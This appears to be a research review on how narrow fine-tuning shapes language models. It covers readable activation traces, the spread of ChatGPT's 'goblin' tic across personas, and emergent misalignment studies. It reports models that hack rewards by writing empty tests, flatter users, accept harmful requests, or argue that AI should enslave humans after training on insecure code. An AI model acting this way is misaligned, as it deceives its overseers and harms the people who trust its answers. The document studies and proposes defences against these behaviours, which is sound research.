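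The researchers then discarded the adapter and trained a fixed set of numbers to add just before the model's answer. On the risk task, adding these numbers worked as well as the adapter. They are the closest match to b yet isolated in a real model. However, the researchers had confined the adapter to one layer, which may favour simple solutions. For some other tasks, they added the fixed numbers only at certain words in the prompt, so those results don't show that a shift applied to every input would be enough.

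Adding a constant shift to a model's activations can change its behavior considerably. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), models that learned only such shifts improved at mathematics almost as much as fully fine-tuned ones. The paper's working assumption is that these shifts can only amplify what a model already contains. If that is right, narrow fine-tuning can make a model mention medicine more often without teaching it much about medicine, by amplifying what it learned in pretraining.

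### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the shift. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, requires the model from before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data.

They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. Then they subtracted one version's activations from the other's and averaged the result separately for each position:

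δⱼ = average over passages of (fine-tuned activation − original activation) at position j

Averaging across passages removes most of what is specific to each one and keeps what they share. The model also has very little evidence about the subject at the start of a text, so its priors should matter most there. The difference was still readable later in a text but usually carried less information.

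The team applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Number of models | What the fine-tuning taught |
|---|---|
| 20 | False facts, through invented documents on subjects such as baking or a drug approval |
| 6 | Harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports |
| 6 | A guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word |
| 1 | A liking for cats, through lists of numbers |

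The difference between activations, δⱼ, is a long list of numbers, so the researchers used an existing technique called Patchscope to interpret it. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "man" followed by "man" and "hello" followed by "hello", and ends with a placeholder. The researchers replaced the activation at the placeholder with δⱼ, multiplied by a suitable factor, and recorded which next tokens the model rated most likely. Because the prompt establishes a pattern of repetition, the model tends to produce a word for whatever the inserted numbers represent.

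The likely tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high" for the model trained on risky financial advice, and "culinary" for one trained on false baking tips. An AI judge rated 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position as relevant to the training, depending on the group of models. The share was much lower when the team decoded either version's activations without subtracting the other's.

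They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference, δⱼ, at every token as it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered finance model wrote "Triple the risk to make returns?" and then recommended growth stocks. The baking model produced a heading for a cake recipe. Steered answers were far closer in meaning to the fine-tuning data than ordinary answers.

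The cat model's training data consisted only of numbers, yet Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The method therefore detected a preference that a reader of the training data would not have found.

### How much an investigator could learn

Choosing striking tokens after the fact is easy, so Minder and colleagues set up a blind test. AI agents built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Some agents received the Patchscope tokens and steered answers, while others received only ordinary answers to the same prompts. All the agents could then send a limited number of further prompts to both versions of the model. Another AI model, given the correct answer, graded their conclusions from 1 to 5.

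| Information given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Broad aim found (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 was easy to earn. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent only had to name the topic. The 91% therefore means that the agent could usually identify the topic of the training, but much less often what the training had taught. Using a different AI judge made little difference to the grades.

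Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the test on three models trained on harmful advice in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The agent's average grade was 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which learns a dictionary of directions shared by the two versions of a model. It found directions linked to the training in ten narrowly fine-tuned models and performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. Both studies relied largely on the same kinds of fine-tuned models, several of them from the same developers, so they do more to confirm the earlier measurements than to show that they apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

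Most of the 33 models had been fine-tuned with adapters, so the shift could be a side effect of adapters. To check this, Minder and colleagues retrained three base models on three sets of false facts, this time adjusting all the weights. The trace was slightly stronger than with adapters. In one model, they could decode relevant tokens from the fine-tuned version's activations without subtracting the original's.

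### Removing the shift

Reading a topic from the activations does not show that the model uses it. To find out, Minder and colleagues removed the shift and measured how well the model then predicted text. They used this formula:

new activation = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

Here h is an activation and P picks out the part of it that lies along δ. The formula takes that part from the original model and everything else from the fine-tuned one. The effect of the shift is then:

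effect = prediction penalty after the replacement − prediction penalty before it

A positive effect means that the shift had been helping. The expected effects follow from the two-number model, where w is 4 and b is 0 after fine-tuning. Putting b back to −4 lowers the theme's probability from 98% to 50% inside the domain, which makes predictions there worse, and from 50% to 1.8% outside it, which makes predictions there better.

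The team tested three small models, each trained on three sets of false facts. Removing the shift made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models. On ordinary web text, removing it improved predictions in the Qwen and Llama models but made them slightly worse in the Gemma model. Replacing Gemma's activations along other directions also made its predictions slightly worse. The fine-tuned Gemma model differed so much from the original that mixing activations from the two was disruptive in itself, so the test provides little evidence about whether Gemma's shift was harmful on web text.

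Minder and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Because every training document shares a subject, the model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time. The results for the Qwen and Llama models fit this interpretation well. The researchers also chose a sensible baseline, differences between activations at random positions in chat data, which had almost no effect in those models.

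Blocking the direction during training was much less successful. The researchers retrained models while continually removing the part of the activations along the differences they had found. The trace became only modestly weaker, and the agent did worse for just one of three models. Presumably the models learned to represent the subject along other directions. The training documents had not changed, so a constant bias toward the subject still helped the models predict them.

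### Mixing in unrelated text

If the shift arises because training never penalises it, adding unrelated text to the training data should shrink it. Minder and colleagues kept the number of false-fact documents at 40,000 and added varying amounts of web text, from one passage for every ten documents to two for every document. They also tested how strongly each model treated the false facts as true, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of true and false accounts.

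Even the smallest addition made the trace much weaker. At a ratio of 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and at 1:2, steering with the difference barely changed how similar the answers were to the training documents. The Qwen model still yielded a few relevant tokens at every ratio.

In the Llama model, the trace fell to the baseline at 1:0.1, but belief in the false facts also fell. The Qwen and Gemma models largely kept that belief, even though their traces also shrank a great deal. A weaker trace could simply mean that the model learned less of everything, and training on fewer documents did reduce both the trace and the belief. The mixing experiment cannot rule out this explanation for Llama. The Qwen and Gemma results are what one would expect if unrelated text mainly pushes b back down.

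The removal test supports this. In models trained at 1:2, the effect of the shift on the fine-tuning data was about half as large as before, even though these models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have moved them further from the original and made any replacement more disruptive.

The smallest addition of unrelated examples worked better than the two-number model predicts. In that model, adding a tenth as many unrelated examples reduced the theme's probability only from 50% to 27%. One possible reason is that real networks represent subjects such as baking strongly, so a few unrelated examples are enough to tie the theme to its domain. But the two results are not directly comparable, because one measures how readable the trace is and the other measures the probability of mentioning cake.

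Unrelated text contains inputs that call for a different response, but not ones that closely resemble the narrow training data. Including similar inputs that called for a different response helped when Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper on spoken phrases as well as silence. Minder and colleagues varied only the amount of web text, so they did not test whether accurate documents about baking would have worked better or worse.

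When the team added ordinary chat data to the harmful-advice models' training data, the trace weakened, but the models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions nearly as often. This spread of harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment, therefore does not seem to depend closely on how easily the training topic can be read from the trace.

### A theme that ordinary answers do not show

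The agents that relied on questioning had 50 prompts but identified the broad aim for only 39% of the models. They did best on the guessing-game models, whose answers openly referred to the game. For many of the others, the training topic was readable in the activations, but ordinary answers showed little sign of it.

This can happen in the two-number model if b begins at −12 instead of −4, which makes the theme extremely unlikely at first. Training until the theme's probability reaches 98% inside the domain then raises w and b by 8 each, so b ends at −4. The odds of the theme on unrelated inputs have grown almost 3,000-fold, but its probability is still only 1.8%. Someone who read a few dozen answers could easily miss it.

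Patchscope and steering both amplify the difference δⱼ. They rescale it to the size of a normal activation, then search for the multiple that gives the clearest or strongest result. A steered model that talks only about stocks therefore shows the direction of the shift, but not how much the shift affects the model in normal use.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the size of the shift in 80 models trained to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of four base models. On neutral prompts, fine-tuning typically moved the activations by 9% to 18% of the ordinary variation between such prompts, measured in squared distance. On prompts about the guessing game, the figure was 26% to 72%, roughly three to five times as much.

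The change is therefore only partly constant, and a large part of it depends on whether the input resembles the training data. The two-number model has the same structure, with log odds that rise by 8 inside the domain and 4 outside. The squares of these increases also have a ratio of 4, but the close match is a coincidence that depends on setting c to 1.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also found good evidence that part of the shift is present before the user writes anything. A chat model receives some fixed text before the user's message, including a short instruction and formatting markers. Because the model reads from left to right, its activations there cannot depend on what the user writes. Yet a tool trained to describe activations in words could often name the secret word from the differences at these positions, which were the most informative overall. The tool also named two of the words,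 "book" and "song", for models with other secrets, so some of its correct answers were accidental. And if the fine-tuning conversations opened with similar fixed text, the model may have learned to associate that text with the game, in which case the differences at these positions may partly be a response to the text.

If a fine-tuned model answers a handful of unrelated questions with no sign of its training topic, that is weak evidence that the topic doesn't affect the model outside the training domain. A readable trace of the topic inside the model is also weak evidence that users will notice anything. The trace may matter most when the input contains little information, but Minder and colleagues did not test this directly, for example by giving their models ambiguous words with one meaning from the training domain.

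### Broader training leaves less of a trace

The method found little in models trained on diverse data. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions, and the activation differences were generally no more informative than the baselines. The exception was one position in a Qwen model, where the decoded tokens included Chinese phrases meaning "under the circumstance" and "on this basis", which may or may not be typical of its chat training. The team had no access to the developers' training data, so it used a public chat dataset as a substitute.

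This fits the explanation, since chat training covers so many subjects that it would not help the model to always expect any one of them. But comparisons between base and chat models are easy to get wrong. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that differences in chat formatting can make the change from training seem to involve two to four times as many directions as it does. Comparing the models on web text avoids much of that problem but could miss a shift that appears only in conversations. There is stronger evidence that chat training leaves no readable subject on unrelated text than that it leaves no constant shift at all.

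In another test, the team compared base models with chat models that had been further trained on false facts, so the difference between them included both the chat training and the false-fact training. The agent identified the false-fact training about as well as before. This relatively short final stage on one subject was easier to identify than the much broader training that preceded it.

Models adapted to a professional field fall between these extremes. Minder and colleagues examined three versions of a small vision-language model, trained on biomedical, food and satellite images. The training examples were much more varied than the false-fact documents, and the trace was almost absent. It was still enough for an agent that saw the activation differences and sent no prompts to do better than an agent with 50 prompts.

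That agent could have done better with the right prompt. When the researchers themselves typed "Tell me about this image" without attaching one, the original model usually declined because the image was missing, but the fine-tuned versions often described the kind of picture they had been trained on.

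## How a habit trained in one setting appears in others

Developers often want a chat model to behave differently for different users, such as tersely for one and playfully for another. They usually describe the desired character in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A habit that a model learns under one system prompt can appear under others, as happened with OpenAI's ChatGPT and the word "goblin".

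### A reward for playful answers

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the company then checked the model for verbal tics, which Wu, Li and colleagues define in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) as recurring expressions that have little to do with what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. A rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and the increase did not alarm OpenAI at the time.

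The habit became obvious with GPT-5.4 a few months later. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user named pants2 reported phrases such as "legal goblins" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins" in ordinary chats. OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen an optional personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

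The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI looked for other causes in the model's reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a task, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

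If the words had been unrelated to the score, the figure would have been around 50%. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the reward responded to the word itself. But training would have made the word more common either way, because answers containing it scored higher.

### From the Nerdy personality to ordinary answers

The model received this reward only when it had the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the prompt. Their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

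For a rare word, multiplying its frequency by some factor is almost the same as adding a fixed amount to its log odds. If training had raised the prior for goblins equally under every prompt, their frequency would therefore have risen by about the same factor with and without the Nerdy personality. Such a change would resemble the constant shift that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. Suppose goblins had appeared in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers, and both rates rose tenfold, to 10% and 0.1%. Most mentions can therefore come from one personality even when the change affects the whole model.

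In actual use, the figures vary more between personalities. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, an OpenAI chart shows that mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, by 737% under Quirky and by 265% under Friendly. PC Gamer puts the rise under the default personality at 64%, and mentions fell under Efficient and Professional. The two models differed in more than the Nerdy reward, and people who choose different personalities probably ask different questions. Still, the habit seems to have spread more to informal personalities than to businesslike ones.

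OpenAI measured the parallel rise during training but inferred its cause, saying the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. A direct test would repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and check whether goblins still became more common elsewhere. OpenAI does not report such a test.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI believes a feedback loop then reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the answers it is given. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to use the word, even without the reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

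The search showed that these words were in the data, but OpenAI did not measure how many came from answers that the Nerdy reward had favoured, or how much the words strengthened the habit.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers dropped after the retirement, but this is weak evidence about the cause. Two thirds of the mentions had come from Nerdy answers, so retiring the personality would have removed most of them even if nothing else had changed.

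GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit. It was never released with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. By then the habit clearly did not depend on the Nerdy prompt, though it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 acquired it from the reward, the reused answers or both. As a stopgap, OpenAI added this instruction to Codex, quoted by Willison (2026): "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

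A small outside test failed to find the habit of using creatures as metaphors. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's explanation, asked five GPT models short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers. The post presents this as evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause. But most of the questions prompted the models for literal goblins or the word itself, not for metaphors, and ten answers are too few to detect a word that appears in one answer in a hundred. The post also quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, which had seen the increase in its own much larger traffic.

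OpenAI's account is unusually detailed. Wu and colleagues report that training on human preferences is a plausible cause of better-known tics such as "delve", but that the exact mechanism remains unsettled.

### Measuring how far a habit spreads

Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's training, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the same kind of spread in models small enough to train many times. They propose that a model's default persona, the character it shows without special instructions, still influences its answers when a system prompt asks for a different character. Training with a prompt that keeps the model close to its default persona should therefore change that persona and affect behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt evokes a very different character, the new behaviour should mostly be limited to that prompt.

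In a preliminary experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small chat model from Alibaba, to accept harmful requests, without using a system prompt. When they added a system prompt instructing the model to refuse such requests, its acceptance rate fell from 100% to 26%. The original model accepted none under the same prompt, so the instruction only partly overrode the behavior learned in fine-tuning.

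For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours, each under 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were:

- mentioning goblins
- reasoning briefly about mathematics problems
- sycophancy, which here meant praising and confirming a user's solution (always correct in training and always wrong in the test)
- reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem

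The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", descriptions of an angel and an amnesiac, and the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

To measure how closely a behaviour stayed with its training prompt, they defined narrowness:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. A model that mentions goblins in 64% of answers under its training prompt and an average of 4% under the others has a narrowness of 60 percentage points. A value near zero means either that the behaviour spread widely or that the model barely learned it, so readers need the rates to tell which. For brief reasoning, the team used the percentage difference in length instead.

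They also measured how far each prompt moved the original model from its default persona. They ran the model on 10,000 passages of web text with each prompt and with no added system prompt, and averaged the activations at the last token of the input. This gave a list of numbers, μ, for each prompt and layer:

distance = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(μ with the prompt, μ without it)]

A prompt that barely changes the direction of the average activations has a distance near 0.

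When a prompt was further from the default, the trained behaviour tended to stay more confined to that prompt. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Distance can be measured before fine-tuning, so a developer could in principle use it to compare prompts. But the correlation was stronger for some behaviours than for others, and Zhao and colleagues caution that distance predicts which prompts will give narrower results but not how far a behaviour will spread.

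A default persona could explain the correlation, but the two-number model of narrow fine-tuning suggests a simpler explanation. In that model, a stronger internal signal for the training domain makes the learning narrower. A distant prompt presumably gives a stronger signal, so the same correlation should appear even if the default persona has no special role.

Both explanations depend on how much a prompt changes the model's internal state, and an unusual text may change it very little. The team trained Llama on risky financial advice, with a fixed sentence as the system prompt, and then asked it general questions unrelated to finance. When the sentence gave a six-digit session number, the model gave misaligned answers 57% of the time with that sentence and 49% with other prompts. When the sentence described the model as a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the figures were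 67% and 28%. The session number was just as distinctive, but the model mostly did not learn to treat it as a condition for giving misaligned answers.

The researchers tested models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind ChatGPT, and chose behaviours that are easy to train and count. They used only fixed system prompts, so it is unclear whether distance matters in the same way when a long conversation or a document sets the context.

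### Where the habit is stored

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of the input a behaviour depends on. While a fine-tuned model processed an input, they replaced some of its activations at one layer with those of the original model. If the behaviour became less frequent, the replaced activations had contributed to it. They replaced the activations for either the part of the input that includes the system prompt or the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the same under every prompt.

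The more widely goblin mentions or reward hacking spread, the less they depended on activations at the system prompt and the more they depended on those at the markers. In a model trained to hack rewards as "a helpful assistant", patching activations at the markers in a single layer reduced hacking from 72% to 46%.

The team suggests that the default persona acts through these shared markers. This is possible, but the markers come after the system prompt and the user's message, so the activations there can also contain information about both. Patching shows where a behaviour can be interrupted, but it gives weaker evidence about whether a persona produces that behaviour.

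### Earlier training can make later habits spread

Correlations cannot show that closeness to the default persona causes a behaviour to spread, so the team also tried to change that closeness. In one experiment, they trained a model on one behaviour without a system prompt, then on the same or another behaviour under a different prompt. Average narrowness was 63.5 points when the model received goblin training only under the second prompt, and 4.8 points when it had also received goblin training earlier. For reward hacking, it fell from 51.0 to 5.8 points.

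Some of this is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the behaviour in the default setting. After that stage alone, the model mentioned goblins in 46% of answers under the other prompts. The second stage raised this to 68%, but the same training on a fresh model produced only 0.4%. Earlier training therefore made the later training spread further. For reward hacking, the second stage added much less, raising the rate from 65% to 71%. Goblin training also reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 to 7.4 points, which earlier training in the same behaviour cannot explain.

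In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model to respond to web text under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt as it would with no system prompt, or as it would under another persona. This stage taught no new behaviour. They then trained the model on each behaviour under the Nerdy sentence. The last three columns give the narrowness in percentage points.

| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
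|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy matched to angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Nerdy matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated prompts matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the Nerdy sentence to the default made all three behaviours spread more, which supports the theory. But the distance fell by 94% while the narrowness of the goblin habit fell by only about a sixth, so distance cannot be the only factor. Matching two unrelated prompts hardly changed the distance, yet it lowered the narrowness for sycophancy by 9 points, so some of the effect on sycophancy may come from extra training of any kind.

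The first row also does not easily explain what happened at OpenAI. When the goblin habit was trained under the opening of the Nerdy prompt, it stayed almost entirely with that prompt, whereas in ChatGPT it spread. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a longer prompt and much larger models, any of which could contribute to this difference. Another possible reason, suggested by the two-stage experiment, is that OpenAI's reused answers entered the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt. They would then have trained the habit in the default setting, making it easier for later goblin training to spread. This would fit OpenAI's feedback loop, but OpenAI does not specify in its account which prompts accompanied the reused answers.

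### Holding the default persona in place

Zhao and colleagues turned the theory into a remedy, persona-preserving regularization. It adds a second penalty to training:

total penalty = task penalty under the training prompt + KL divergence from the original model under the default prompt

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the next-token probabilities of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original, when both answer without a system prompt. The model can therefore change its answers under the training prompt, but changes to its default answers increase the penalty. In the two-number model, the penalty supplies the missing unrelated inputs and keeps b from rising.

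The team tested the method on two behaviours, mentioning goblins and reward hacking, both trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no KL penalty | Other prompts, no KL penalty | Training prompt, with KL penalty | Other prompts, with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0 | 39.4 | 61.0 | 4.5 |
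| Llama, goblins | 60.1 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |

The penalty applied only to answers given without a system prompt, but it also limited the behaviour under prompts not used in training. Mixing the original model's default answers into the training data worked about as well.

The method confined these behaviours without removing them, but it did more in reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader gave full marks if the model wrote its own test function and that function ran without an error, so an empty test could earn the maximum reward. The training prompt described an expert programmer. The team then measured accuracy and reward hacking on new problems, including under a prompt that forbade hacking.

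| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking when forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| With a KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Across four test prompts, ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking in 42% to 55% of answers, and persona-preserving regularization reduced this to at most 0.2%. With inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, hacking still occurred in 23% to 45% of answers. A standard KL penalty, which compares the model with the original model under the training prompt, also eliminated hacking, but it prevented most of the improvement in accuracy.

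The result on hacking is much better supported than the one on accuracy. Each trained model's accuracy is an average of three runs that varied by several percentage points. With no system prompt, ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve accuracy.

It is also unclear why hacking disappeared under the training prompt, where the new penalty did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the model happens to try it, and that the penalty made such attempts rarer in every setting. In the supervised experiments, however, every example demonstrated the behaviour. The Nerdy reward resembles the grader, because it could favour goblins only after the model had mentioned some. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the penalty might have prevented the habit even under the Nerdy prompt, but they tested the penalty on goblins only with supervised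 examples.

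## From topic to outlook: what models infer from narrow examples

Fine-tuning can spread a habit that looks the same wherever it appears, such as mentioning goblins. It can also spread an attitude that no single example states. A set of programming examples, for instance, may reflect indifference to the person asking for help. Experiments since 2025 have found that such an attitude can appear in answers to questions unrelated to the topic of the examples.

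### Insecure code and its controls

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. The requests never mentioned security.

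The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, as expected. The team then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model rated each answer for harm and coherence, and the team left out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. These included arguments that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The group had named this effect emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper.

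The researchers compared the model with three others:

- One learned to answer the programming requests with secure code.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for flawed code, for example to use in a class.
- One learned to comply with openly harmful requests.

None of the other models became broadly misaligned in the way the insecure-code model did. The model trained to comply carried out harmful requests, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused them.

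The educational version is the most informative control because the assistant's code is identical. If training on flawed code were enough to cause the problem, both models should have shown it. The two datasets differ in what the reply implies about the assistant. Giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it is helpful, but giving it without warning to someone who trusts the assistant is careless or hostile. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its replies.

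The odds formula can illustrate how this might work. Suppose each example is r times as probable if the assistant is hostile as if it is well-meaning. After N examples:

final odds = starting odds × r^N

With invented starting odds of one to a million and r = 1.2, the hostile reading becomes more likely than not after 76 examples. In the educational version, a well-meaning assistant would give the same reply, so r is 1 and 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged. The formula treats the examples as independent pieces of evidence, which exaggerates how fast the odds grow.

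A conference poster for *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test on a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. The probability of a misaligned answer was 58% when the insecure code came from a speaker labelled "Assistant" and 6% when it came from "User_2". With secure code, the figures were 3% and 2%. The label seems to affect whose character the model learns about, although "Assistant" may also bring in expectations about AI from pretraining.

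### Separating the topic from the attitude

In one clear case from the insecure-code experiments, the training topic spread to unrelated questions. After fine-tuning on code, the base model answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues had to present their questions as part of a web application to test its attitudes. Models already trained to chat could usually answer in ordinary sentences. Chat training therefore seems to have limited the spread of the topic more than the spread of the attitude.

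The misalignment still depended partly on how closely a prompt matched the format of the training data. Misaligned answers became more common when the team asked for answers as Python text. The team also trained a model on number sequences that GPT-4o had written under an instruction to be evil, and removed that instruction from the training data. This model was most misaligned when a question resembled the number exercises in its training.

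With code, topic and attitude can be hard to tell apart even within one answer. Some models trained on insecure code listed benign plans for ruling the world but included a command that deletes files. Betley and colleagues did not count this as emergent misalignment because the command is just more insecure code.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by using ordinary advice instead of code. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Training on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%.

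These rates do not separate topic from attitude either. Suppose a bored user asks for something to do. If the model recommends betting their savings on one stock, both the financial topic and the recklessness have spread. If it suggests mixing sleeping pills with alcohol, only the recklessness has spread. Both answers count as misaligned. An ordinary suggestion to read about pension funds would count as aligned, although the topic has spread. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to score every answer separately for topic and attitude.

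*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem with a test called EMERGE, which removes questions that belong to the training domain, such as requests for malware when the model learned from insecure code. The researchers applied it to eight models and thirteen training sets, using 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. For twelve of the sets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. But EMERGE filters only the questions, so the reckless stock tip to a bored user would still count as misalignment.

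In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. The resulting models were misaligned to a similar degree, while models trained on correct advice in the same areas were not misaligned. So a model can pick up a misaligned outlook from bad advice on very different topics. The kind of harm varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, whereas models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

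An attitude can spread even when the training data have no recognisable topic. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model, misaligned after training on insecure code, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

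Inside a model, topic and attitude seem to be partly separate. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model with adapters so small that each could add only one direction to the activations. According to a summary on the website of MATS, a research training programme, six of these adapters contributed to general misalignment and two affected only the training domain. This fits the earlier finding that mixing in chat data made the training topic harder to detect in a model's activations but did not remove most of the model's misaligned answers.

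The exact rates of misalignment are less reliable than comparisons between models. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that making the test questions longer substantially changed the measured misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment and then seemed to remove it with a few good examples, but much of that quick recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. These problems affect a comparison less when both models answer the same questions and were trained on answers of similar length.

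### Defensible answers with a political slant

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether training data must be harmful, as the insecure code and bad advice were, to have such broad effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of 50 to 200 answers that a reasonable expert might give about economics, music, food safety or workplace policy.

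For economics, the researchers wrote 200 technical questions, such as how to choose a tax base. Anthropic's Claude then answered each question in three ways. The right-leaning answers emphasised incentives and the costs of regulation, the left-leaning answers emphasised market failures and inequality, and the balanced answers gave a textbook view. The instructions banned any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics. The researchers reviewed every answer, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

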